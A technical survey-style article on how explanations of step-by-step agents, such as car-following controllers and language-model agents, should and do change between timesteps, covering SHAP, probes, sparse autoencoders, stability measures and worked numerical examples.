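# Temporal consistency of explanations for agents acting over long episodes

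## Explaining an agent that acts step by step

Temporal consistency is the degree to which successive explanations of an agent's behaviour agree with one another as the agent acts. Most explanation methods explain a single output of a neural network, such as the label it gave a photograph or the score it gave an applicant. A program that drives a car or works through a long task on a computer produces hundreds or thousands of outputs in a row, and applying such a method to each one produces as many explanations. Consecutive explanations are often similar, but sometimes they differ sharply although little seems to have happened. It is then unclear whether the agent began to act on a different basis or the method is unreliable.

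### The agent and its episode

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. At each timestep t, it receives an observation, o_t, and takes an action, a_t. Its policy, π, is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action, and is now usually a neural network. Engineers often train the policy by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward. A policy may return a single action or a probability for each possible action. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses the second definition.

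An agent might control a car that must keep its distance from the car ahead. In *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026), such an agent observes its own speed, the difference in speed between the two cars, the bumper-to-bumper gap and the time gap. Its action is an acceleration between −4 and 2 metres per second squared. An episode is one complete run. In *An online evolving framework for advancing reinforcement-learning based automated vehicle control* (2020), the simulated car picks a new acceleration every 0.25 seconds, and the episode ends after 800 steps, or earlier if the gap exceeds 200 metres or the cars collide.

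The designer chooses the length of a timestep. The car in *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) acts every 0.1 seconds. If it closes in on the car ahead at 2 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 20 centimetres between neighbouring steps, compared with half a metre if it acted every 0.25 seconds. Neighbouring explanations will therefore tend to look more alike at the faster rate, even if neither the policy nor the explanations are any better. For a language model, the unit is even less obvious, because a timestep may be a token (a word or piece of a word) or a whole turn of a conversation.

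An observation is rarely the whole state of the world. The car's sensors measure the gap; they do not register that the driver ahead has just seen a red light. An agent with a partial view may need what it saw earlier, so *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) defines the policy over the history, the record of all observations and actions so far:

h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, a_(t−1), o_t)

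If the latest observation happens to contain everything relevant, the policy can ignore the rest.

### Scores, internal readings and words

An attribution gives every input a score for its contribution to an output. Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, computed attributions for an agent that resembles the car above and drives on a single-lane road with changing speed limits. Their agent has seven inputs and one action, ranging from −1 (full braking) to +1 (full acceleration). They used SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among the players who earned it. The SHAP scores and a base value, which is the action the network would give without information about any of its inputs, add up to roughly the actual action.

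At 270 metres into a test drive, the base value was 0.08. The car's speed of 21.7 metres per second contributed −0.78, its previous acceleration +0.09, and the current speed limit of 33.3 metres per second +1.45. The four inputs about upcoming limits contributed the remaining 0.16, for a total of 1.0. On this account, the car accelerated fully mainly because the current limit was high. Liessner and colleagues then computed the scores at every timestep and coloured each input's curve by its scores, so that a viewer can follow the influence of an input such as the speed limit along the road.

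Attributions treat the network as a box with inputs and outputs, while other methods examine what happens inside it. Each layer of the network produces a vector of numbers x, called its activation. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from x. To build one for the car, a researcher records x at thousands of timesteps, labels each according to whether the car ahead was braking, and fits weights w and an offset v so that σ(w·x + v) is near 1 for braking and near 0 otherwise (σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1). Applying the probe throughout an episode gives a curve of readings. High accuracy shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the policy uses it. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, accordingly describe methods of this type as typically correlational.

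A probe also finds only the concept that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites x as a small number of active features from a large learned dictionary and then rebuilds x from them. Its encoder and decoder are

z = TopK(ReLU(W(x − b) + c), k)

x̂ = Dz + b

The activation x has d numbers and the code z has n, where n is usually much larger than d. The vector b is a learned offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Each row of the matrix W measures one feature in x, and c shifts each of the n results up or down. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, however close the kth largest and the next one are. Entry i of z is then the strength of feature i. Each column of the matrix D is one feature's direction in activation space, so the reconstruction x̂ is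 b plus a weighted sum of at most k such directions. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small.

The keep-the-largest rule appears in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied it to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), training a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 activations. Published versions vary slightly. Gao and colleagues leave c out of their TopK encoder. They apply the ReLU in their code but omit it from their formula, since the k largest values are almost always positive. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes the ReLU in its formula and sets W equal to the transpose of D.

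Nothing in the training rewards features that people can name. A person or a language model names them afterwards, usually from the inputs that activate each feature most, and the names can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every instance of "stop" still got a high score. In the car, a feature named "danger" might respond only to a short gap.

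Explanations in words are the easiest to read. Some are the reasoning a language model writes before it acts, and others come from a separate system that describes the model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a short English text and another to turn the text back into an activation, with a reward for closely matching the original. The text plays the role of z in a sparse autoencoder. The reconstructions capture 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, and a reader can inspect a description for each token of a transcript.

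### The series e_1, e_2, …

One formula covers all of these:

e_t = E(π, h_t, ω_t)

E is the explanation method with all its settings, π the policy, h_t the history up to step t, and ω_t the random choices the method makes at that step. The explanation e_t may be a list of scores, a probe reading, the vector z or a piece of text. An episode of T steps produces the series e_1, e_2, …, e_T.

The formula includes the random choices because they can change the result even when everything else is fixed. To score an input, SHAP simulates the network not knowing it by replacing its value with values from a stock of ordinary observations, the background data. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the scores therefore depend on the background data and on chance as well as on the model. In the method of Fraser-Taliente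 and colleagues, the describing model samples its words from its own probabilities, so two runs on one activation can give different texts. The spread between such reruns on a single timestep is the noise floor. A trained probe or sparse autoencoder has no such spread because it returns the same reading every time, though a second one trained from a different random start might not match it.

It also matters what e_t explains. Beechey and colleagues distinguish between an agent's behaviour (why it brakes now), the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes, and they found that earlier work often confused the three. A car's estimate of its future reward can drop for reasons that don't affect how hard it brakes. Here, e_t explains behaviour unless stated otherwise.

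### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what produced the agent's output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping the two separate. To show why, they describe a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text as the grounds for a model's answer, choosing random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because nonsensical highlights would warn them of errors, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

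Explanations in words are especially prone to this problem. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), research on language models' explanations of themselves has prioritized plausibility, and most evaluations measure little else. The method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has this problem too. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, it may produce a description that names a king the passage never mentions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but that the text can still misdescribe what the activation does.

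Researchers usually test such an explanation by intervening on the model. Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark an experiment on a language model that had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The explanation was that an internal "Texas" feature led to the answer "Austin". When the experimenters replaced that feature with a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the swap would probably have failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on a model writing a couplet. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, converted both versions into activations, and steered the model in the direction of the difference. The rhyme changed to match about half the time, which is evidence of a causal link but hardly shows that the description is complete. This result fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness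 is a matter of degree and that researchers will probably never find a strictly faithful explanation.

A series of explanations looks more plausible when it changes smoothly from step to step than when it jumps about. A designer can always make it smooth by averaging the explanations over the last ten steps, but at the moment the car brakes for an obstacle, the averaged explanation would still mostly describe cruising.

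### What a sequence adds

Unlike a classifier's inputs, which are normally unrelated, an agent's inputs depend on earlier ones. The gap at one step is the gap at the previous step plus a small change, and the agent causes part of that change. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) observe in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* that the agent visits the next state only because of the action it took in the last one. Eight hundred explanations from one episode are therefore far from eight hundred independent pieces of evidence. A method that errs at one step will often err in the same way at the next, where the input is almost identical, so agreement between the two explanations is weak evidence that they are correct.

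A decision may also depend on something that happened much earlier. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that in partly observable environments, missing information about the distant past can bias what the agent learns. A car may slow down for a sign it passed a minute ago, and a language model may refuse a request because of an instruction in the first message. An attribution that scores only the current observation cannot identify such a cause. Designers sometimes include a little information about the past in the agent's input. The car of Liessner and colleagues receives its own previous acceleration, and the attributions show that this input pushes the new action in the same direction as the old one, which makes sense because the reward penalises jerky driving.

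A single strategy can last for many steps. "Close the gap, then settle at two seconds behind" may govern several hundred accelerations, no two of them equal. Some agents have strategies built explicitly into their design. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes hierarchical policies in which a high-level policy selects among low-level ones, each trained for a sub-task. In most neural networks, the boundaries between strategies are not marked, and a list of scores for each action may not reveal them.

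Few works explain sequences of actions. Saulières counted 13, compared with 90 that explain single actions and 176 that explain a policy as a whole. Chaduvula and colleagues compared attributions for an ordinary classifier with attributions for a language-model agent. They found that attributions ranked the classifier's inputs stably (a rank correlation of 0.86) but could not locate what had gone wrong in a particular failed run of the agent. Their attributions for agents related broad categories of behaviour, such as correct tool use, to success across many runs, so they did not test a series of explanations within one run.

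Jacovi and Goldberg found that the literature assumes a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. Neighbouring timesteps supply hundreds of candidate pairs, but whether the assumption applies to them depends on what counts as similar. Between step t and step t + 1 the policy stays the same, while the history gains one action and one observation and the method draws new random numbers. A half-metre change in the gap may make no difference to the policy, or it may be enough to make the car start braking. One therefore has to establish when e_t and e_(t+1) should agree before treating a disagreement as evidence about the agent or the explanation method.

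## When an explanation should change between steps

Explanations at consecutive steps can differ for at least four reasons. The situation may have changed, for example because the gap to the car ahead has shrunk. The agent may have changed its decision or strategy. The explanation method may have made a different arbitrary choice, such as drawing another random sample. Or the concept in the explanation may have changed meaning inside the network. Several of these causes may operate at once. An observer who sees only the two explanations cannot tell which causes are present, but an experimenter with access to the policy can test for each.

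### Tests for the four causes

The easiest test is to rerun the method on the same timestep with new random seeds, since any difference must then come from the method. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran this test on lending, income and health data rather than on an acting agent. When a model refused one applicant a loan, SHAP ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same model and applicant ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest. If these explanations had come from consecutive timesteps of an agent, an observer would probably have concluded that the agent's reasons for acting had changed.

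How often the highest-ranked input changes between runs depends on the data and the model. For one type of network and a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, it differed in 43 per cent of pairs of runs. With the same type of network and about 1,000 borrowers, the input that usually ranked first did so in 96 to 97 per cent of runs. An experimenter therefore has to measure the noise floor for the agent being studied. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each method 50 times per input and found that the scores of unimportant inputs tend to overlap more than those of important ones, so a swap between ninth and tenth place means less than a change in first place.

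Rerunning an explanation with new seeds does not reveal the effect of arbitrary choices that stay fixed across runs. For example, SHAP reruns agree much better when the background data are a few cluster averages instead of randomly drawn observations. But on the large lending dataset, the three leading inputs often no longer matched those that SHAP found with the full background. In 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons, the mismatch exceeded a threshold that Hwang and colleagues derived from randomly perturbed rankings. They do not call this an error, since a different background defines a different quantity. Anyone who sees a change between two timesteps should therefore check that it persists when both explanations are repeated with another background. Selection rules such as a sparse autoencoder's TopK need a similar check. When a feature drops out between two steps, a slightly larger k will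 show whether it is inactive or ranked just below the cutoff.

To test whether a change in the situation changed the explanation, the experimenter can take the observation at step t + 1, restore one value from step t and leave the rest unchanged. If the old explanation returns, that input produced the change. The edited observation should be one that could occur. The car in the previous section observes the gap in both metres and seconds, so changing only one creates an impossible observation, and the network's response to it may mean little.

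Some changes in the situation should not change the explanation. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) says that when the relationship between an anomaly detector's inputs and its target changes, the inputs that explain its outputs should ideally change too. That is reasonable for a model that has learned the new relationship. But if the road ices over and a car with a fixed policy has no input for ice, the policy computes the same function as before, so a faithful explanation stays the same even if the car now drives badly.

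Comparing the actions at the two steps shows whether the decision changed, but a network can reach the same action in several ways. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson et al., 2022) describes different "logic paths" to the same label. For example, a car may hold its speed because the road is clear, or because the car just ahead is moving equally fast. To test for such a difference, the experimenter can make the same edit at both steps, such as shortening the gap by a metre. If the car then brakes at only one step, its behaviour differs even though the original actions were equal, and the explanations should probably differ too.

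Detecting a change in what a concept means requires a test inside the network. Suppose a probe for "the car ahead is braking" reads 0.9 at both step 50 and step 500, and the experimenter pushes the activation along the probe's direction at both steps. If the push makes the agent's car brake harder at step 50 but has no effect at step 500, the concept's effect on the policy has changed even though the reading has not, and giving the same explanation at both steps would hide that change. The result would be inconclusive if the agent's car was already braking as hard as it could at step 500.

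### The case for stability

Most formal work on the subject starts from the view that similar inputs should have similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, give two arguments for it. An explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly constant near that point. And people who want to use it to predict what the model will do with slightly different inputs can do so only if it still applies there. Their measure of instability at an input x is the largest value of

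‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over all neighbours x′ within a small distance ε of x. The numerator is the change in the explanation and the denominator is the change in the input. If the ratio stays below some finite number near x, the explanation is locally Lipschitz continuous there. The measure is local because nobody expects very different inputs to share an explanation. There is no ideal value, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it to compare methods with one another.

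Most methods did poorly when tested by a trial-and-error search for the worst neighbour. In one test, two almost indistinguishable photographs of a dog got the same label with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their saliency maps were very different. A weaker version of the test considers only neighbours from a real dataset, which suits cases such as categorical data, where tiny artificial changes make no sense.

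Agarwal and colleagues object that this measure assumes the model behaves in the same way on x and x′. In a toy classification task, they found neighbours that got the same label as the original point although their internal representations were far from it and resembled those of the other class. They argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour does. Their relative measures therefore take the largest value of

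‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / max(‖Δ‖, ε_min)

where the division by E(x) is separate for each score and ε_min is a small number that prevents division by zero. There are three choices for Δ:

- relative input stability uses the proportional change in the input, (x − x′)/x;
- relative representation stability uses the proportional change in the network's internal activations;
- relative output stability uses the change in the network's raw output scores, before it picks a label.

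Higher values always mean less stability. Agarwal and colleagues tested seven methods on credit, bail and income data, using 50 perturbed copies of each of 100 test points. No method was completely stable, but SmoothGrad, which averages the network's gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best on the representation and output measures. Because the measures use proportional changes, inputs with scores near zero can dominate the result. A score that rises from 0.001 to 0.011 counts as a change of 1,000 per cent, which could be a problem for an agent with many inputs that rarely matter.

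Stability of this sort is now a standard criterion. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists it as "continuity", and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones. But the criterion is meant for input changes that leave the model's behaviour largely the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola have in mind changes too slight to affect the prediction much, Agarwal and colleagues compare only inputs with the same predicted label, and *Unifying VXAI* refers to changes that ideally do not affect the model's behaviour.

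### Why the next timestep is not a small perturbation

An agent's consecutive timesteps may differ more than the inputs compared in a perturbation test. The experimenter chooses a perturbation to be small and harmless, but the agent's next observation depends on the world and on its own action. For a driving agent, the gap to the next car may change by 20 centimetres, or another car may cut in. The agent's action may also change, and users often ask about the moments when it does.

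Real steps also change related inputs together. When the gap in metres shrinks at constant speed, the gap in seconds shrinks with it, but random noise added to each input separately breaks that link. Real steps are the better test in this respect, and the dataset version of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure comes closest to them if its neighbours come from recorded episodes. But an episode contains only one next step from each point, while the Lipschitz measure is based on the worst case among all nearby inputs. A fragile method may look steady for a whole drive because the car never encounters a nearby input whose explanation is very different.

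Then there is memory. Many agents carry an internal state m_t from step to step and update it with each observation, so that m_(t+1) = F(m_t, o_(t+1)). Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, prove for such a network that

‖m_(t+1) − m_t‖ ≤ L_m ‖m_t − m_(t−1)‖ + L_o ‖o_(t+1) − o_t‖

if F is Lipschitz continuous with constants L_m for the memory and L_o for the observation. The memory can therefore keep changing after the observation has stopped. With L_m = 0.9, the bound still allows 35 per cent of the original movement ten steps later. A car waiting behind a stationary lorry might receive exactly the same observation twice and have good reason for two different explanations. Dividing by the change in the observation would then mean dividing by zero. The denominator has to include the history or the internal state, as in Agarwal and colleagues'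 representation measure.

### A car that brakes at ten metres

Suppose a car brakes at −4 metres per second squared when the gap is under 10 metres and otherwise holds its speed. In one timestep the gap goes from 10.1 to 9.9 metres. Let the score for the gap be the car's actual action minus the action it would take at an ordinary gap of 30 metres, which is zero. The score is 0 at 10.1 metres and −4 at 9.9 metres. The explanation has changed by 4 and the input by 0.2, so the ratio of the two changes is 20. For a step from 10.01 to 9.99 metres the ratio is 200, and for a step from 10.001 to 9.999 metres it is 2,000. The ratio grows without limit as the step across the 10-metre threshold shrinks, even though every score is correct.

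The ratio also depends on the length of a timestep. If the car acted ten times as often, the step across the threshold would be a tenth as long and the ratio ten times as high, even though the car would drive almost the same way.

A gradient-based explanation would be perfectly stable by the stability measure, but it would miss the only input that matters, the gap. The slope of the action with respect to the gap is zero on both sides of the threshold, so the gap gets a score of zero at both steps.

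Sengupta and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call an explanation locally faithful if, for some positive constant c and all x′ near x,

d(E(x), E(x′)) ≥ c ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

where d is a distance between explanations and f is the model. If the output jumps by 4 however close the two inputs are, the explanations must stay at least 4c apart, and no such method can be stable at that point. The condition is a thin notion of faithfulness, since the scores could jump for the wrong input and still satisfy it. It also excludes some good explanations. If a car accelerates by 0.1 metres per second squared for every metre of gap beyond 20, the number 0.1 describes the policy correctly at every step and never changes, although the action does. "Brake below ten metres" is likewise as true at 10.1 metres as at 9.9. A faithful explanation of the action must jump at the threshold, while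 a faithful statement of the rule need not.

Most neural networks that output an acceleration are continuous, so a real policy would brake over a narrow range of gaps instead of at a single point. This limits the ratio, but the limit may be too high to be useful. According to *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021), the ratio for SmoothGrad cannot exceed the model's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the size of the added noise. With noise of 0.1 metres, the limit is 20 for a car that goes from no braking to full braking over one metre, and 2,000 for one that does so over one centimetre. A policy that chooses between separate actions, such as "brake" and "hold", does switch between them at a single gap.

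Dividing by the change in the output largely solves the problem in this example, since the explanation and the action both change by 4 and the ratio is 1. But Agarwal and colleagues' measures compare only inputs with the same label, so they would leave this pair out if "brake" and "hold" were labels. A continuous action has no labels, so someone has to decide how far two accelerations can differ and still count as the same behaviour.

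At the other extreme, an explanation that never changes scored 1, or perfect stability, on Sengupta and colleagues' temporal measure. However, a linear model using the inputs that this explanation ranked highest explained none of the variation (an R² of −0.0002). An explanation that always returned the average attribution also scored 1 for stability, with an R² of 0.23. Gradient times input, an ordinary attribution method, scored only 0.21 for stability but had an R² of 0.87. The data were again not from an acting agent. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that stability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. "Necessary" seems too strong given the results for gradient times input and their own theorem. Elsewhere they say that abrupt changes are to be expected when the underlying signal enters a new regime, which is easier to defend.

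Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether explanations should be robust when the model is not, and answered that it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model may want an exact trace from output to input, including its erratic parts. Someone who wants to learn about the phenomenon behind the data needs the aspects the model uses consistently, so the explanation may even have to be more stable than the model. A person investigating why a car braked is usually debugging, and so may want the exact trace.

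### What a listener needs

People who follow an agent through an episode will mind if something they learn later makes an earlier explanation look wrong, but hardly if the explanation for braking differs from the one for cruising ten seconds earlier. Planning researchers, who study agents that work out a whole sequence of actions in advance, call an explanation monotonic if nothing learned later invalidates it.

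In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues treat an explanation as a list of corrections to what a person believes about a robot. The explanation is complete if the robot's plan is the best one according to the corrected beliefs. It is monotonic if it stays complete whatever else the person later learns about how the robot works.

In one example, a robot must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm lowers the torso automatically. A person who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks in its arm before carrying a block across the room. The shortest complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. When the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, they expect a separate crouch because they don't know that tucking in the arm lowers the torso. The plan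 looks wrong to them again, even though everything they heard was true. A monotonic explanation, which stays complete as the person learns more, would have been that tucking in the arm lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso.

This protection can make explanations longer and slower to compute. In one block-stacking problem, the person's beliefs differed from the robot's on ten points. The shortest complete explanation had two corrections and took 35 seconds to compute, while the shortest monotonic one had three and took 1,101 seconds. The gap was smaller in some other problems, and in some logistics problems the monotonic search was faster.

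*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a later study with human participants, suggests that people asked to be brief give explanations that may later become invalid. Participants explained a route to a teammate who had an outdated map. When there was no limit, most pointed out all the differences between the maps. When asked to give as little information as possible, most gave the shortest complete explanation. Such explanations can become invalid once an agent has to explain several plans in turn, as happens in a long interaction. The study did not test monotonic explanations.

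Monotonicity is different from temporal stability. "The road is clear" and "the gap is under ten metres" are different explanations, but the second does not undermine the first if they refer to different moments. Monotonicity guarantees only that an explanation will not be undermined by further true facts about the robot's model of its task, so it does not help if that model is mistaken. The method also needs a good idea of what the person believes and an explicit list of what is in the robot's model, which a neural policy does not provide.

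An agent can also spread an explanation over the episode and give each part when it becomes relevant. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) presents three ways to do this. The first ensures that each new part leaves all the earlier actions understandable. The second considers only the next action. The third is like the first, but allows that several plans may be equally good and requires only that the robot's actions so far fit one of them.

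In a test of these methods, people supervised a simulated Mars rover and had to flag questionable actions while solving puzzles on the side. Two of the rover's 30 actions were random. Of 150 recruits, 94 gave valid responses, after the experimenters excluded those who missed the random actions. Participants who got the explanation in parts judged 85 to 87 per cent of the actions correctly, compared with 80 per cent for those given the shortest complete explanation at the start. They also flagged about five actions on average, rather than seven. When the experimenters split the complete explanation at random, accuracy fell to 75 per cent, so the timing of the parts mattered.

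The results are less informative about consistency. Accuracy and workload did not differ significantly between the three methods, although one of them does nothing to preserve earlier explanations. With 18 to 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Another possible reason is that people busy with a demanding task don't look back at earlier explanations.

*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) describes HEX-RL, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play text adventure games, which explained both single steps and whole episodes. It is now mainly of historical interest, since it used small language models and averaged about 28 per cent of the available score over nine games. The agent kept a graph of facts about the game world, such as "egg is in nest". To explain a step, it took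 the facts to which the network gave the most weight when choosing the action and turned them into simple sentences. Such an explanation cannot show why the agent picks up a lamp that earns no points now but will be essential in a dark room much later.

For the episode-level explanation, Peng and colleagues recorded hundreds of games and looked for steps that depended on one another. If every game that contained "open egg" also contained "take egg", they treated opening the egg as a reason for taking it. Two filters then narrowed the list. One kept actions to which a language model trained on human gameplay assigned a high probability, and the other kept steps that shared an object or a place, or that mattered for the score.

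Participants read a game with explanations of both kinds and rated them from 1 to 5. The episode-level explanations scored significantly higher on only one question, whether the reader could understand the sequence of actions in light of the goal. The two kinds scored about equally on the others, including readability and confidence in the agent. Episode-level explanations tended to fail in games where many paths led to the same place, because the method had trouble identifying the important steps.

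These ratings measure how plausible the explanations seem. The episode-level method infers reasons from events that tend to occur together across many games, but co-occurrence does not show that the agent took the egg in order to open it. In a separate comparison, adding the filter trained on human games made readers more confident in the agent's choices and the explanations easier to understand. That filter favours steps a human player would have taken, whether or not they were related to the agent's own reasons.

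## Measuring change between successive explanations

Researchers use several measures of the difference between explanations at successive timesteps, e_t and e_(t+1). For the same pair of explanations, one measure can indicate a large change and another a small one.

### Two lists of scores

Suppose an attribution gives each of n inputs a score, and e_t,i is the score of input i at timestep t. The simplest measure is the mean absolute difference:

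(1/n) Σ_i |e_(t+1),i − e_t,i|

It has the same units as the scores, which makes it hard to compare across agents or methods. The Pearson correlation has no units:

r = Σ_i (e_t,i − ē_t)(e_(t+1),i − ē_(t+1)) / √(Σ_i (e_t,i − ē_t)² · Σ_i (e_(t+1),i − ē_(t+1))²)

where ē_t is the average score at step t. Cosine similarity uses the same formula without subtracting the averages. The top-input overlap discards the scores and keeps only the set A_t of highest-ranked inputs, such as the top 20 per cent of pixels in an image:

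|A_t ∩ A_(t+1)| / |A_t ∪ A_(t+1)|

Suppose a car has three inputs (the gap, its own speed and the speed limit) whose scores change from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The absolute differences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, with a mean of 0.2. To compute the correlation r, we subtract the average score of 1/3, which leaves (0.267, −0.033, −0.233) and (−0.033, 0.267, −0.233). The products of these deviations add up to 0.037 and the squares in each list to 0.127, so r is about 0.29. The top-ranked input changes from the gap to the car's own speed, so the overlap for the top input is zero.

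| Change in scores | Mean difference | Pearson correlation | Cosine similarity | Top-input overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (1.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | 0.007 | −0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |

When every score doubles, the mean difference is larger than when the two leading inputs swap places, but the correlation is 1. Both results are valid. For someone who wants to know which input mattered most, the doubling changes nothing. But if the scores add up to the action and the car now brakes twice as hard, the doubling is the entire change, and the correlation does not register it. In the last row, the three inputs matter almost equally, so a tiny shift makes the correlation negative and the overlap zero.

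Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took absolute scores and divided them by their sum, so that doubling every score made no difference. They were testing how far invisible changes to a photograph could alter its saliency map, and cared only about relative importance. For an agent, taking absolute values can hide a reversal in an input's effect. An input that pushes towards braking at one step and equally hard towards accelerating at the next would look unchanged.

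For saliency maps there is also the movement of the centre of mass. If H_t(p) is the score of the pixel at position p, the centre is

c_t = Σ_p p · H_t(p) / Σ_p H_t(p)

and the measure is the distance from c_t to c_(t+1). One of the attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues aimed to move this centre as far as possible, because it often captures the user's attention. But if the scores move from the middle of the road to both kerbs equally, the centre stays where it was. The measure also requires inputs that have positions, which a speed and a speed limit do not.

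An older benchmark uses the mean absolute difference, under the name "continuity", to measure smoothness within a single explanation. *Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 attribution methods on networks that classify a whole time series at once. Each explanation has a score for every point in the series, and continuity is the mean difference between the scores of neighbouring points. On a dataset with 500 points per series, a method called Dynamask was the smoothest at 0.016, partly because its training includes a smoothing term. Occlusion, which hides parts of the input, scored 0.054 and plain gradients 0.123. Continuity doesn't measure change between explanations, so a method could score well at every timestep of an episode while its explanations differ completely from one timestep to the next.

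### One feature over time

A sparse autoencoder has thousands of features, so it is often easier to follow each one separately. Let z_t be the strength of a feature at step t and z̄ its average over T steps. Its lag-1 autocorrelation is

Σ_(t=1…T−1) (z_t − z̄)(z_(t+1) − z̄) / Σ_(t=1…T) (z_t − z̄)²

*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that a standard sparse autoencoder lowered the average autocorrelation of features between successive steps from 0.435 to 0.277 on video. A feature that is on for five steps and then off for five has an autocorrelation of 0.7, while one that alternates between on and off for ten steps has −0.9, so the measure distinguishes a single switch from flicker. It also depends on length, since a single switch halfway through 100 steps gives 0.97. For a feature that is equally strong at every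 step, the measure is undefined (zero divided by zero), even though the feature is perfectly stable.

The smoothness score of Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, takes account of how much the model's activation x_t changed as well. For one text, it is

(1/n′) Σ_i max_t |z_t,i − z_(t−1),i| / ‖x_t − x_(t−1)‖

where n′ is the number of features active at least once and each step is a token. Bhalla and colleagues then average over texts, and lower values mean smoother features. As Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, the division avoids penalising a feature for changing when the input itself changes sharply.

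Because the score keeps only each feature's largest ratio, it cannot distinguish a switch from flicker. If the activation moves by 2 at every step, both features in the ten-step example score 0.5. The score also depends on an arbitrary scale, since doubling every feature strength and halving the decoder directions doubles the score without changing the reconstruction. Averaging can also lower the score without making the underlying features steadier. In one model, the slow features of Luo and colleagues scored 0.034 as running averages, while the token-by-token activations being averaged scored 0.263.

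### Four measures on heart ultrasound

Noh and Chan (2026), in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation*, applied several of these measures to the same explanations. Their networks outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound videos from EchoNet-Dynamic, a public collection, and don't act on anything. One is a U-Net, an image network that takes a single frame as input. The other five are ConvLSTM U-Nets, which use a layer with memory to combine five frames. These were trained each with a different spacing between frames (1, 4, 6, 8 or 10). All six networks were about equally accurate.

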